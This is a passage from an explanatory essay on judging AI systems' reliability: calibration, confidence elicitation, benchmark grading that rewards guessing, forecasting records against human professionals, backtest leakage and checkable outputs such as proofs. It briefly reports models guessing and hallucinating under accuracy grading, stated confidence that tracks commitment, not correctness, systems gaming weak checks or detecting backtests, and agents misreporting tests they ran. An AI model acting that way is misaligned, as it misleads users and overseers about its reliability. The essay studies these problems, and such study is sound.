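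This forecaster never looks at the sky, so calibration alone can't show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. The theorem is less useful for explaining actual AI systems, because the method needs a long series of forecasts and prompt feedback on each one. A language model that answers unrelated questions and gets no feedback on its answers can't be using this method. If such a model is calibrated on new questions, it probably has some information about how often it is right, though that could be only its average success rate.

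Calibration can also fail within groups. Suppose a program states 80% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses, and 80 are correct. Of the 100 patients, 80 have common diseases, and the program is right about 72 of them, or 90%. The other 20 have rare diseases, and it is right about only 8, or 40%. The program is perfectly calibrated over all 100 patients, but its stated confidence is twice its accuracy for those with rare diseases. Stating a confidence for each case therefore doesn't remove the reliabilist's problem of choosing the right group.

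In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a response called multicalibration, which requires a system to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, not just overall. The groups can overlap, so the same patient might count among women, people over 70 and people scanned on a certain machine. A developer searches for a group in which the share of true claims at some stated probability clearly differs from that probability, moves the probability for those cases towards the true share, and repeats. In the example, changing 80% to 90% for common diseases and to 40% for rare ones lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12. Every correction lowers the score on the data the developer uses, and the score can't go below zero, so the process has to end.

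Multicalibration handles far more groups than anyone could check by hand. But the developer still needs enough cases from each group and a record of the feature that defines it. If nobody recorded which machine took a scan, the developer can't correct for the machine. Some groups also can't be identified in time to adjust the stated confidence, because a doctor may not know that a patient's disease is rare until after the diagnosis.

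### Getting a number from a language model

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model must answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability it gives to "C" can serve as its confidence in C. Longer answers are harder to score this way because the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

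Written reasoning also makes token probabilities a less useful measure of confidence. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give the token "C" a very high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare token probabilities with other measures.

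A simpler method is to ask the model for a number expressing its confidence, which also works when the company that runs the model doesn't disclose token probabilities. A variant is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

The remaining common method is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong, a warning that one title alone would not have given.

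Checking whether a model's answers agree takes more computation than asking for its confidence, because the model has to answer the same question several times. It also can't detect errors that the model makes consistently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 every time, so at least five of its ten answers agreed on the same wrong number.

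*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 685,000 long answers that up to 20 models gave to science and mathematics questions. Only agreement between answers was well calibrated. The confidence levels that models stated clustered around a few high values, and they had no correlation with accuracy in models with instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. Instruction tuning was also associated with nearly all the token probability going to one option, whether right or wrong.

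Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, differed by developer. Token probabilities became concentrated on few options in OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but stayed spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose written reasoning considered several options. Müller and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they could not test this because they had no access to those methods.

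A model trained only to predict text can be calibrated about facts. One explanation is that training penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. If a model's probabilities for some kind of text were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that this calibration can carry over from tokens to meanings in base models, which have had only the initial training on text. When they sampled many answers and grouped them by meaning, the share of samples in a group was a good guide to whether that answer was right.

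Their theory predicts that this works when a model can easily predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed. Written reasoning should therefore break the calibration, because the model can't predict where its reasoning will lead. Their experiments confirmed this and showed that instruction tuning also breaks the calibration.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Müller and colleagues, who found agreement well calibrated for the same kinds of model and answer where Nakkiran and colleagues found it poorly calibrated. The two teams used different tests. For multiple-choice questions, Müller's team had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, which may be easier to get right than an open question. Part of their evidence is a correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be strong even if every confidence is ten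 points too high. Agreement between samples is probably the best of the easily obtained signals for many tasks, but eight matching answers out of ten don't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right.

### Overconfidence and difficulty

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, six sets of questions ranging from science trivia to logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

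The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. On the logic problems, where average accuracy was 58.6%, the models were overconfident. On science trivia and questions about a short passage, every model except the smallest was underconfident. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence.

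A version of this effect can appear even in an unbiased system. Suppose a system can't tell hard questions from easy ones, states 80% confidence for all of them, and is right about 80% of the time. If a researcher then separates the questions that proved hard, the system will look overconfident on those and underconfident on the rest.

To rule this out, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which the difficulty is visible in the question. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American actuarial tables give the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were more confident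 when the range was wider, but the increase was too small.

Reasoning models did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, against 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, with 79.8% confidence and a score of 53.0%. For the reasoning models, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the rest. It isn't clear how much of this came from the reasoning, because these models also tended to be larger. Some may also have seen the actuarial tables in training.

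*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same dependence on difficulty in 12 models. On standard tasks, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from −2.5 percentage points for Claude to 40.8 for a small Qwen model. On hard tasks, the gap was larger for every model, ranging from 19.6 points for Claude to 62.9 for the same Qwen model. A figure such as "nine points overconfident" therefore depends on the test as much as on the model, and someone asking harder questions than those in the test should expect a larger gap.

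The gap also depended on what the models had to rate. On the standard tasks, for ten of the twelve models, estimates of success based on how much effort a task would take were closer to accuracy, on average, than stated confidence was.

### What does the stated number track?

Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct, as it was for System C. The problem is bigger if the stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right.

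Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by having a model answer a question and then, in a separate step, rate its confidence. Kumaran then told the model, for the first time, that it could either commit, and a fictitious user would see the answer, or abstain, and the user would see "I don't know". This let Kumaran compare how well the confidence rating predicted the model's choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

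In four models that answered without written reasoning, the ratings were weak evidence of correctness. Their AUC ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the model, questions and rating scale, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. The ratings predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, with an AUC that was on average 0.16 higher across all 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and scale, which included four reasoning models. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap between the two.

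This doesn't yet show that the ratings measure anything besides correctness. If a model's rating only estimated whether its answer was right, and the model abstained whenever the rating fell below a cut-off, the rating would predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly, because some well-supported answers are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder of the ratings on a ten-step scale still predicted abstention, with a median AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.49.

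That test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the available evidence about correctness. The assumption is reasonable for those models but doubtful for reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran also found supporting evidence inside one model, Gemma 4. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUC of about 0.94, from its internal activity just after it had answered and before any mention of abstaining. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66.

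*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four models, stated confidence helped predict when the model would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. So "95%" from a language model may mean something closer to "this answer would not be withdrawn" than "answers like this are right 95 times in 100". The two claims overlap, since the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every test, but they are different, and a reader needs to know the second.

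Wording can also affect confidence. If a model gives the same answer to two phrasings of a question, its confidence should be about the same, because the answer's chance of being right has not changed. Xia and colleagues call this robustness. They add that confidence should stay the same when only the phrasing of the answer changes, and should change when its meaning does. They tested five ways of obtaining confidence on nine models and found that methods with good calibration or discrimination often failed one of these requirements. A benchmark normally uses one wording throughout, so a good score may not hold for users who phrase their questions differently.

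### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

When a model is uncertain, it can also abstain by stating its uncertainty and giving no answer, but many models seldom do. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors, usually called hallucinations, to two stages of training. The initial training on text produces them even if the text contains no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should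 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Calibration can lead to errors. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It is calibrated, since each date has about one chance in 365 of being right. But when it generates an answer, it picks one date, and the reader sees "15 June" with no sign that the other 364 dates were equally likely.

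Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up selecting for guessing.

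On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6%, wrong on 76.8% and almost never abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it made more than three times as many errors.

The remedy they propose is an old one, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

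p − (1 − p)L

points. Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means that p/(1 − p) must be greater than L. To make the break-even point fall at a chosen confidence t, set

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point at t = 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess is worth making, as in ordinary accuracy grading. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −56.2.

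The proposal's new feature is an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question itself. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry. A model given the penalty can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

### Telling models the penalty, and training them on it

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answered twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. In the table, "net score" is the average score per question with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

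| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with agreement check | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The agreement check raised every model's net score but lowered its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. Stating the penalty also helped all four models without further training.

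The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. The agreement check raised scores at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by never answering. They were still answering many questions on which their chance of being right was below the 75% or 90% needed to justify answering at those penalties. This is expected given the hard-easy effect, since SimpleQA is difficult.

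Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A model that abstains well when told the penalty might still guess in an ordinary conversation, where it would have to infer how much an error matters.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried training a model directly on the penalty, but this failed. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, each with a random threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model learned to abstain more, but it did so about equally often whatever the threshold, even when t was 0 and a wrong answer carried no penalty.

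What worked better was to have the model state a confidence p with every answer and to leave the decision to a fixed rule, which accepts the answer if p is at least t and otherwise treats it as an abstention. Wu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the break-even point at t. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a correct answer the average comes to 2p − p², and for a wrong one to −p². Both fit a single formula, with v equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

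reward = v − (p − v)².

The reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. It rewards the model both for solving the problem and for reporting its real chance of having solved it, and the model no longer has to adapt its behaviour to a different threshold each time.

Wu and colleagues measured how much letting a model abstain improved its ratio of right to wrong answers on a set of hard mathematics problems, averaged over thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the small model gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. This suggests that a model can learn to report its chance of being right as a skill separate from knowing the subject. The SimpleQA result is weaker evidence than the mathematics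 result, because a model that gets most questions wrong can achieve a low calibration error by giving nearly every answer a low confidence, much as System A did with its 50%.

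## What does a record of forecasts show?

Most of the tests so far used questions whose answers were already known. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or its developers may have tuned it until it did well on that particular test. Neither can happen with a question about next month's election, because the correct answer doesn't exist yet when the system reports its conclusion. A few weeks later, everyone can see the answer. Forecasting is therefore the cleanest test of whether an AI system's conclusions deserve belief, at least where the forecast doesn't change the outcome.

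### Ten professionals and ten bots

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has run tournaments for AI forecasters since 2024, in a series it now calls FutureEval. The entrants are bots, programs that use language models to research a question and submit a forecast. In most seasons, a team of professional forecasters has answered some of the same questions. Metaculus picks these professionals for their records on the site.

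*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported on the spring 2026 round. The bots answered 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose ten bots for the comparison by ranking them on the questions that the professionals had not answered. Ranking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those.

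Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On such a question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. The score is negative if the humans gave it the higher probability.

The bots' average score in the summer 2026 round was −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the professionals gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, that score corresponds to a bot forecast of 69.8%. The average a year earlier, −20.03, corresponds to 57%.

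| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean the teams are probably equal, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. The rough interval in the last row, worked back from the p-value, is more informative. It runs from the professionals being about six points better to the bots being about six points better. Six points is the difference between giving an event 70% and giving it 66%. Either side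 may therefore still have a modest advantage, but a gap like the one in mid-2025 is very unlikely.

The bots' scores fell between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though language models were improving. Each season uses different questions, and most of the intervals are wide, so small changes in the table mean little. The change from spring to summer 2026 could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

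This record is also that of a team of the ten best bots, not of AI forecasters in general. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer round, and four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot. Someone who asks a single chatbot for a forecast can't assume it will be as accurate as the team's.

People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest by late August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though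 he also works with Preseen. AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP reported that no AI had won before. But fifty questions is a small sample, and the winner among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as skilled.

### ForecastBench

The other main record comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes software that gathers new questions every night and sends entrants a fresh set every two weeks. Half are now "dataset questions", which the software makes by applying templates to public data series. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the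 price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

For a human benchmark, the organisers recruited 39 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments. They answered 200 questions in July 2024, and their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

Newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder than the older ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 of their market questions that had been resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003 (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). Their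 adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, which means they beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model uses everyone's answers to estimate the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute considered this significant because such questions often require judgement about one-off events. It also said that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that the human forecasts it used for comparison were from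 2024.

### How strong is the parity finding?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people. In *Not So Fast*, it also complained that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The second complaint is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the participants see and discuss each other's forecasts about halfway through the nine-day exercise. But each question drew only about eight forecasters, and Good Judgment normally uses at least 16.

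The age of the baseline is a bigger problem. GPT-4.5, released in 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so comparing them on dataset questions depends on older models that shared questions with both. Older models do worse as their knowledge goes out of date. The statistical model could treat this decline as a rise in question difficulty, which would make newer systems look better than they are. ForecastBench limits the problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates a year after their training data ends. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

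This objection does not apply to Metaculus, whose professionals make new forecasts each time. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that humans still led by a large margin. The results published by then supported that claim, but neither of the 2026 rounds published since has shown a clear lead. Two records with different people and questions now show no clear difference between the best AI systems and skilled humans, which is better evidence of near-parity than either alone.

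ForecastBench has so many entries that some could also rank highly by chance. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three had fallen below them as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better.

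Without the correction, two did better, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus defends reporting these results because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That defence works for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as a benchmark in 2024, but less well for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped a leaderboard based partly on the same results.

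Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions concern data series, where a machine can look up long histories and compute how often something has happened. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute agrees that dataset questions may favour AI and reports dataset and market questions separately. The objection doesn't make the record less accurate, but it limits the kinds of questions the record applies to. As with the model that diagnosed common heart diseases better than rare ones, users need to know how accurate the system is on questions like their own. A record on riots and inflation rates is little help to a government wondering whether a new regime will keep its treaties.

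### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and an entrant can submit that price as its own forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that 26 of 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

Suppose a market price implies an 80% chance that a treaty will be signed, and a model with access to that price also forecasts 80%. If market prices are well calibrated, the model's copies will be too, and they will get a good Brier score. A reader who doesn't follow the market can reasonably rely on the model, much as they could rely on a newspaper that reprints the weather service's forecast. But a reader who has already seen the price learns nothing from the model. The agreement shouldn't make that reader more confident, because when the market is wrong,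 the copy will be wrong in the same way.

A forecast can therefore be accurate without adding any information. To measure how much entrants added, Dominus calculated the Brier Index score of a copier who simply submitted the market price shown. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define this index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The copier would have scored 70.93 on market questions in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above the copier, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 above.

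ForecastBench also runs some models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. So nearly all of their apparent skill on market questions came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

A forecast that matches the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it, though. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasters would agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". If that person had weighed other evidence first, their agreement gave the price some support, but nobody could tell from the forecast alone whether they had.

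A forecast that is less accurate than the market's can still improve on it when the two are combined. Suppose two events both happen. The market had given them 90% and 50%, and an AI system had given them 50% and 80%. The market's Brier score is 0.13, and the system's is 0.145, which is worse. But the average of their forecasts, 70% and 65%, scores 0.106, which beats both, because they made their large errors on different events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found this with real questions from active markets. Its system was less accurate than the market price, but the best combination gave the system about a third of the weight and did better than either alone. For someone who can already see a market price, whether adding the system's forecast improves on that price is a more useful test than the leaderboard.

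### Tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often "backtest" a system by asking it to forecast past events as if from a date before they happened. This is a less clean test than real forecasting, because the answer already exists and the system may have access to it.

A model may have learned the outcomes of forecasting questions during training. To avoid this, developers can limit the test to questions resolved after the model's training data ends, but Karger and colleagues warn that the published end dates are estimates and that later training may add newer facts.

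Web search is harder to control. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages from before a given date on 393 questions that had since been resolved. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer, compared with 55% for DuckDuckGo's filter. Leaks happen because, for instance, website owners update old pages and old articles carry links to recent news. These leaks can make an almost uninformative forecaster look skilled. Forecasts from leak-free documents had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With documents that gave the answer or strongly hinted at it, the score improved to 0.10.

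Search results can leak information about later events even when every page predates them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that search only because of what happened in Washington on 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also leak information. If a company closed in 2024, few news articles will mention it in 2025, so someone who writes questions from those articles is unlikely to ask about its 2025 results. A system that detects it is in a backtest could therefore infer from a question about a company's 2025 results that the company survived.

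One remedy is to have the system search a copy of the web saved on the forecast date. The forecasting company FutureSearch enforces a cutoff for each question on its own servers, so that no tool returns a later document. The company says that backtests then rank systems in much the same order as live questions do. That would justify using backtests to choose between systems, but the scores could still be too high.

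In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) tried to limit leakage by filtering searches by date, having a language model screen the results, cutting off data series at the forecast date and blocking websites that would give the answers. A later audit put the remaining leakage rate at 1.5%. He also took his questions from ForecastBench, whose software had gathered them before the events.

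On 400 such questions, Kevin Murphy's system beat a simple baseline that returns the market price by 3.7 index points on market questions, while other leading systems could not be distinguished from the baseline. The result is impressive, but the comparison is not quite fair because the other systems submitted their forecasts before the events, so only his could have benefited from leaked later information. When he deliberately let his system see such information, its score on market questions rose by 14.0 points. Live forecasts would settle whether any of the 3.7 points came from leaks.

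### From weeks to decades

Even a perfect record on live questions would cover only questions that have resolved. FutureEval's questions resolve within a few months. ForecastBench includes questions about data series up to ten years ahead, but it began in July 2024 and has no horizon between one year and three. By December 2026, it had therefore tested no forecasts of these series more than a year ahead. Its first ten-year forecasts come due in 2034.

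Long-running prediction market questions don't fill the gap, because the ones that resolve early are unrepresentative. "Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030?" can resolve before 2030 only if the answer is yes. Anyone who scored such questions as they resolved would see the yes answers long before the no answers.

A good short-term record is some evidence that a system can make good long-term forecasts. Both require finding relevant evidence, noticing how often similar things have happened and avoiding overconfidence, so a system that fails at questions about next month deserves little trust on questions about the next century. But errors too small to matter over a month can grow over longer periods. Suppose a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each month and a forecaster puts it at 1%. On a one-month question, this error adds only 0.000025 to the expected Brier score, which is too little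 for any realistic tournament to detect. Over 20 years, the true chance of at least one disaster is 70%, but the forecaster, assuming a constant monthly rate, will say 91%.

The rate probably won't stay constant, either. Over a few weeks, "nothing much will change" is usually a good forecast, and a system can build an excellent record by relying on it and adjusting for the latest news. Over decades, the result depends on which slow trends continue and which new things appear, and a record of short-term forecasts is little test of how well a system judges either. Forecasts about 2050 also tend to be right or wrong together. If a forecaster is wrong about economic growth, their forecasts of energy use, migration and public debt may all be wrong, so a hundred such questions provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

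People's forecasts offer limited help here. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some very important areas. They could also match well overall and still be poorly calibrated at the longest horizons.

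The best available way to judge long-range forecasts is to score a system's forecasts over progressively longer periods. If its advantage over a simple rule such as "no change" holds up at three months, one year and three years, that record gives some support to a five-year forecast. If the advantage shrinks towards zero by the third year, the record gives little support to a confident 20-year forecast, however good the system is at predicting next month. But developers will have replaced the system many times before anyone can score its 20-year forecasts. Until then, people can check whether its answers are consistent with each other, but that can't show that they are true.

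## When can a conclusion be checked without waiting for events?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 until 2050, but some conclusions contain everything needed to check them. For example, if a system reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to see whether it is right.

Finding the factors of a number takes longer than checking them. The obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, until one divides it exactly. That happens at 83, the 23rd prime, so finding the factors takes 23 divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as numbers grow. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the number of divisions the method may need, but only about quadruples the work of multiplying by hand. Faster ways of factoring exist, but with the known methods for ordinary computers, checking large factorisations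 still takes far less work than finding them.

Counterexamples work the same way. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can confirm this with a few minutes of arithmetic, and it disproves the conjecture. If their search had found nothing, no such quick check could have shown that the conjecture was true, because it covers infinitely many cases and would need a proof.

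### Why the system's reliability hardly matters

Suppose a system asked to factor a number gives the right factors only once in a hundred tries. A user who multiplies out every answer will reject the 99 wrong ones, and can be as sure of the one that passes as if it came from a system that never made mistakes. The multiplication justifies the user's belief, so the system's low reliability wastes time but doesn't make the belief any less warranted.

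This works only if the check is good. Let r be the share of the system's answers that are right, and f the share of wrong answers that the check lets through. If every right answer passes, the share of passing answers that are right is

r / (r + (1 − r)f).

| Share of the system's answers that are right | No wrong answers pass | 1 in 1,000 wrong answers passes | 1 in 20 wrong answers passes |
|---|---|---|---|
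| 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 17% |

If the check is perfect, passing answers from the two systems are equally believable, but with the weakest check in the table, a passing answer from the worse system is probably wrong. The value of f can also depend on the system. No system can get a wrong answer past a check by multiplication, but a system trained to pass a weaker check may learn to produce just the wrong answers that the check misses. Surviving criticism is one of these weaker checks, because the critic may have overlooked the error.

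### Software tests and proofs

Programmers usually check a program with tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose an AI system writes a program to identify leap years, and the program checks only whether the year is divisible by four. It will pass a test for every year from 1901 to 2099, 199 tests in all, but get 2100 wrong, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

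Tests sample a program's behaviour, so they give the same kind of warrant as a track record. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, the program's failure rate is probably below about 0.1%, since a program that failed that often would get through 3,000 random tests only about 5% of the time. But this holds only if the tests resemble the inputs that the program will meet in use. The leap-year tests were numerous, and they all came from the wrong two centuries. (Whether an agent really ran the tests it reports is a separate problem.)

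A proof covers every case. Someone trying to prove that the program follows the leap-year rule for all years would find the mistake at 2100, which the program wrongly counts as a leap year. But the proof needs a precise statement of the rule. If the person who wrote that statement also believed that every fourth year is a leap year, the proof would succeed even though the program is wrong.

### What a proof checker does

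Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first writes the statement that for all whole numbers a and b, if both are even, then a + b is even. The definition of "even" usually comes from Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, where a number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k.

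The author then writes the proof. If a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), which is again a number added to itself. The author can leave the rearranging to a tactic, a small program that fills in routine steps. Lean turns this into a proof with every step written out and passes it to the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. The kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules of the logic, the definitions, earlier theorems and the axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof.

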